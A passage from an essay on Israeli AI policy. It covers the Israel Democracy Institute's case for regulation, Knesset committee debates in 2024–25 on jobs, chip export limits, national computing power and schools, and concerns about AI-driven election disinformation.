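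A Knesset researcher thus read the institute's opinion and included its arguments in a paper for legislators. This is better evidence than the opinion alone, but it is still not testimony. The best public clue about the hearing is an advance notice, Ynetnews' *Knesset discussing dangers of artificial intelligence*, which lists the institute among the bodies expected on a Monday in June 2023. Neither the notice nor Goldschmidt's paper records a statement by an IDI representative at the hearing.

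The objection about foreign developments was only partly right, because Israel's preference differed from Europe's approach but not from that of its closest ally, the United States. Goldschmidt described an EU draft law that would ban social scoring and predictive policing, put strict duties on high-risk systems and require developers of large general models to reduce risks and register their models. In a November 2020 memorandum, however, the White House told federal agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard.

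The government could also argue that a law would soon be out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the draft policy appeared, and EU legislators, who had started earlier, had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text already under negotiation. This is a serious argument in Israel, where the Knesset was slow to update its privacy law and might have left a flawed AI law in force for many years.

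The other two objections are stronger because they do not depend on what other countries do. Relying on existing law instead of a new AI law works only if the existing law is adequate. Even after Amendment 13, Israel's privacy law lacked substantive rules, and a company that wanted to train a model on customers' records would have found little guidance in it or in the AI policy.

Voluntary rules are even harder to justify in the public sector. Customers can sometimes leave a company whose AI they distrust, but nobody can choose a different border authority or police force. The passenger bill and the Shin Bet memorandum both involved databases that the state could analyse by computer, and the police were already using the controversial airport algorithm. A policy aimed mainly at the market would miss these uses.

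None of this proves that Israel needed a single AI law, since better privacy legislation and separate rules for public bodies could deal with much of the problem. The institute's position, as summarized, is compatible with that approach, because the institute rejected relying on soft regulation alone and also wanted legislators to amend the related laws.

### Debates without a bill

From 2024, Farkash-Hacohen chaired a Knesset subcommittee on AI and advanced technologies. She had published the 2022 policy as a minister and was pressing the next government to do more, mostly on investment and infrastructure. In May 2024 she said the subcommittee had held hearings on ethics and regulation and on deepfakes during the war. Both subjects were much closer to the institute's work than most of the subcommittee's later topics.

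Several AI debates over the next nine months had no bill on the agenda:

- On May 15, 2024, the subcommittee discussed jobs, according to the Knesset's *Protocol No. 3* of the AI subcommittee (2024).
- On December 9, 2024, the State Control Committee took up a report by the state comptroller, as recorded in the Knesset's *Protocol No. 164* of that committee (2024).
- On January 13, 2025, the Health Committee discussed AI in healthcare, the subject of the Knesset's *Protocol No. 288* of the Health Committee (2025).
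- On January 15, 2025, the subcommittee debated whether Israel was falling behind other countries, in the Knesset's *Protocol No. 9* of the AI subcommittee (2025).
- On February 11, 2025, the Science and Technology Committee turned to AI in schools, in the Knesset's *Protocol No. 58* of the Science and Technology Committee (2025).

A general debate lets committee members question officials, publicise a problem and press ministries to act. It cannot produce an amendment, because the committee has no bill before it. Even an expert who persuaded everyone present would have to wait for a ministry or an MK to write one.

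The institute is not on the attendance lists for the debates on jobs, the comptroller's report, Israel's ranking or schools. The lists do not show whether a committee had invited it, but the subcommittee heard from other research bodies. The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a defence and strategy think tank, attended the debates on jobs and ranking. The Mosaic institute for AI policy and ALTER, an organisation concerned with the long-term future, also attended the ranking debate.

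The agenda helps to explain who came. Two days before the January 15 debate, the Biden administration had announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told members that the United States had put Israel in a middle group of about 150 countries, with a basic cap of 50,000 advanced processors. An agreement with Washington could double the cap. (The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.)

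Ariel Sobelman of INSS argued that the problem would remain even if the limits ended. Without enough computing power of its own, he said, Israel would build applications on other countries' models and depend on foreign data centres. He compared this to depending on others for water, wheat or energy. The most powerful machine he described in Israel was a private Nvidia computer rated at 41.5 petaflops, compared with 1,742 for the strongest in the world. The government's planned supercomputer, which did not yet exist, would have reached 99 petaflops, enough by his estimate for thirteenth place.

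Sobelman asked the government for a national vision, a strategy run by one body with real authority, and a minimum level of computing infrastructure. He told the committee that the venture capitalist Michael Eisenberg, who had sent a video, would also call for an urgent national strategy under a single body. Daniel Schreiber, chief executive of the insurer Lemonade and chair of Mosaic, was to present the vision.

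According to Goldschmidt, an expert project had recommended spending NIS 10 billion over five years and creating a dedicated directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. A later government committee proposed NIS 5.2 billion and preferred to use existing bodies. By June 2023 the director of the national AI programme put the planned total at NIS 1 billion. Participants in the expert project said that such a limited programme would keep Israel from becoming a leading power in AI.

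Both IDI and the investors thought the government was doing too little, but IDI wanted regulation, such as rules on whether a ministry may use an algorithm to decide who gets a benefit, while the investors wanted more computing power, including access to chips for start-ups. Meeting one demand would not meet the other. The two would conflict if new rules were slow or expensive to follow, especially for small firms, a worry that members of IDI's own drafting group had raised about privacy law in 2016.

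Not everyone in industry opposed a role for the state. At the debate on jobs, Tomer Simon, chief scientist of Microsoft Israel, quoted the economic historian Karl Polanyi's argument that states create free markets. He wanted the government to ensure that companies developed and used AI safely and responsibly, and that the whole economy benefited. His position is closer to IDI's than the call for faster investment is, though he did not ask for a specific law.

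Mickey Levy, chair of the State Control Committee, complained that no single government body was in charge of AI and that a national programme begun six years earlier still had no final approval. Without such a body, an institute that wants regulation has to persuade several ministries before anyone drafts a bill.

The schools debate came closest to IDI's usual concerns. The committee chair, Yasser Hujirat, listed pupils' privacy among the challenges, and the Privacy Protection Authority sent a representative. The Education Ministry said that 120,000 of the country's 200,000 teachers were taking structured training and that it would hold its first matriculation exam using AI that year.

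### Elections and protection from AI

AI can affect an election without hacking. In his paper for the Knesset, Goldschmidt explained that language models make it cheap to write misleading messages, adapt them to different audiences and distribute them widely. He warned that usual remedies such as fact-checking and teaching users to recognise false information might not work well against such messages. The EU draft he described classified systems that influence voters in political campaigns as high-risk.

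Before Israel's 2026 election, Shwartz Altshuler discussed on a podcast from the Israel Democracy Institute's *AI and Democracy* how various actors could use AI to flood public debate with confusion and disinformation, and what regulators could do about it. The podcast was not testimony to a Knesset committee, though podcasts may influence legislators.

A candidate's official campaign can comply with a duty to label AI-generated material, but an anonymous or foreign account can ignore it. A broad ban on misleading content would reach more of these accounts, but it would also give officials or judges more power over political speech during a campaign. A rule on who paid for or distributed a message avoids some of that danger, but it works only if investigators can trace the message.

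Her work has since moved towards the harm that AI can do to individuals. In April 2026 the institute published a book she co-wrote on safeguarding people in the age of AI. It covers physical, mental, cognitive, financial and social harm caused by product design, malicious use or both. Its central concept is *muganut*, roughly the condition of being protected, which the book treats as something that must be built into the structures around people. Legislators who took this approach would start with the injury and ask who could have prevented it, whether a chatbot company or a ministry.
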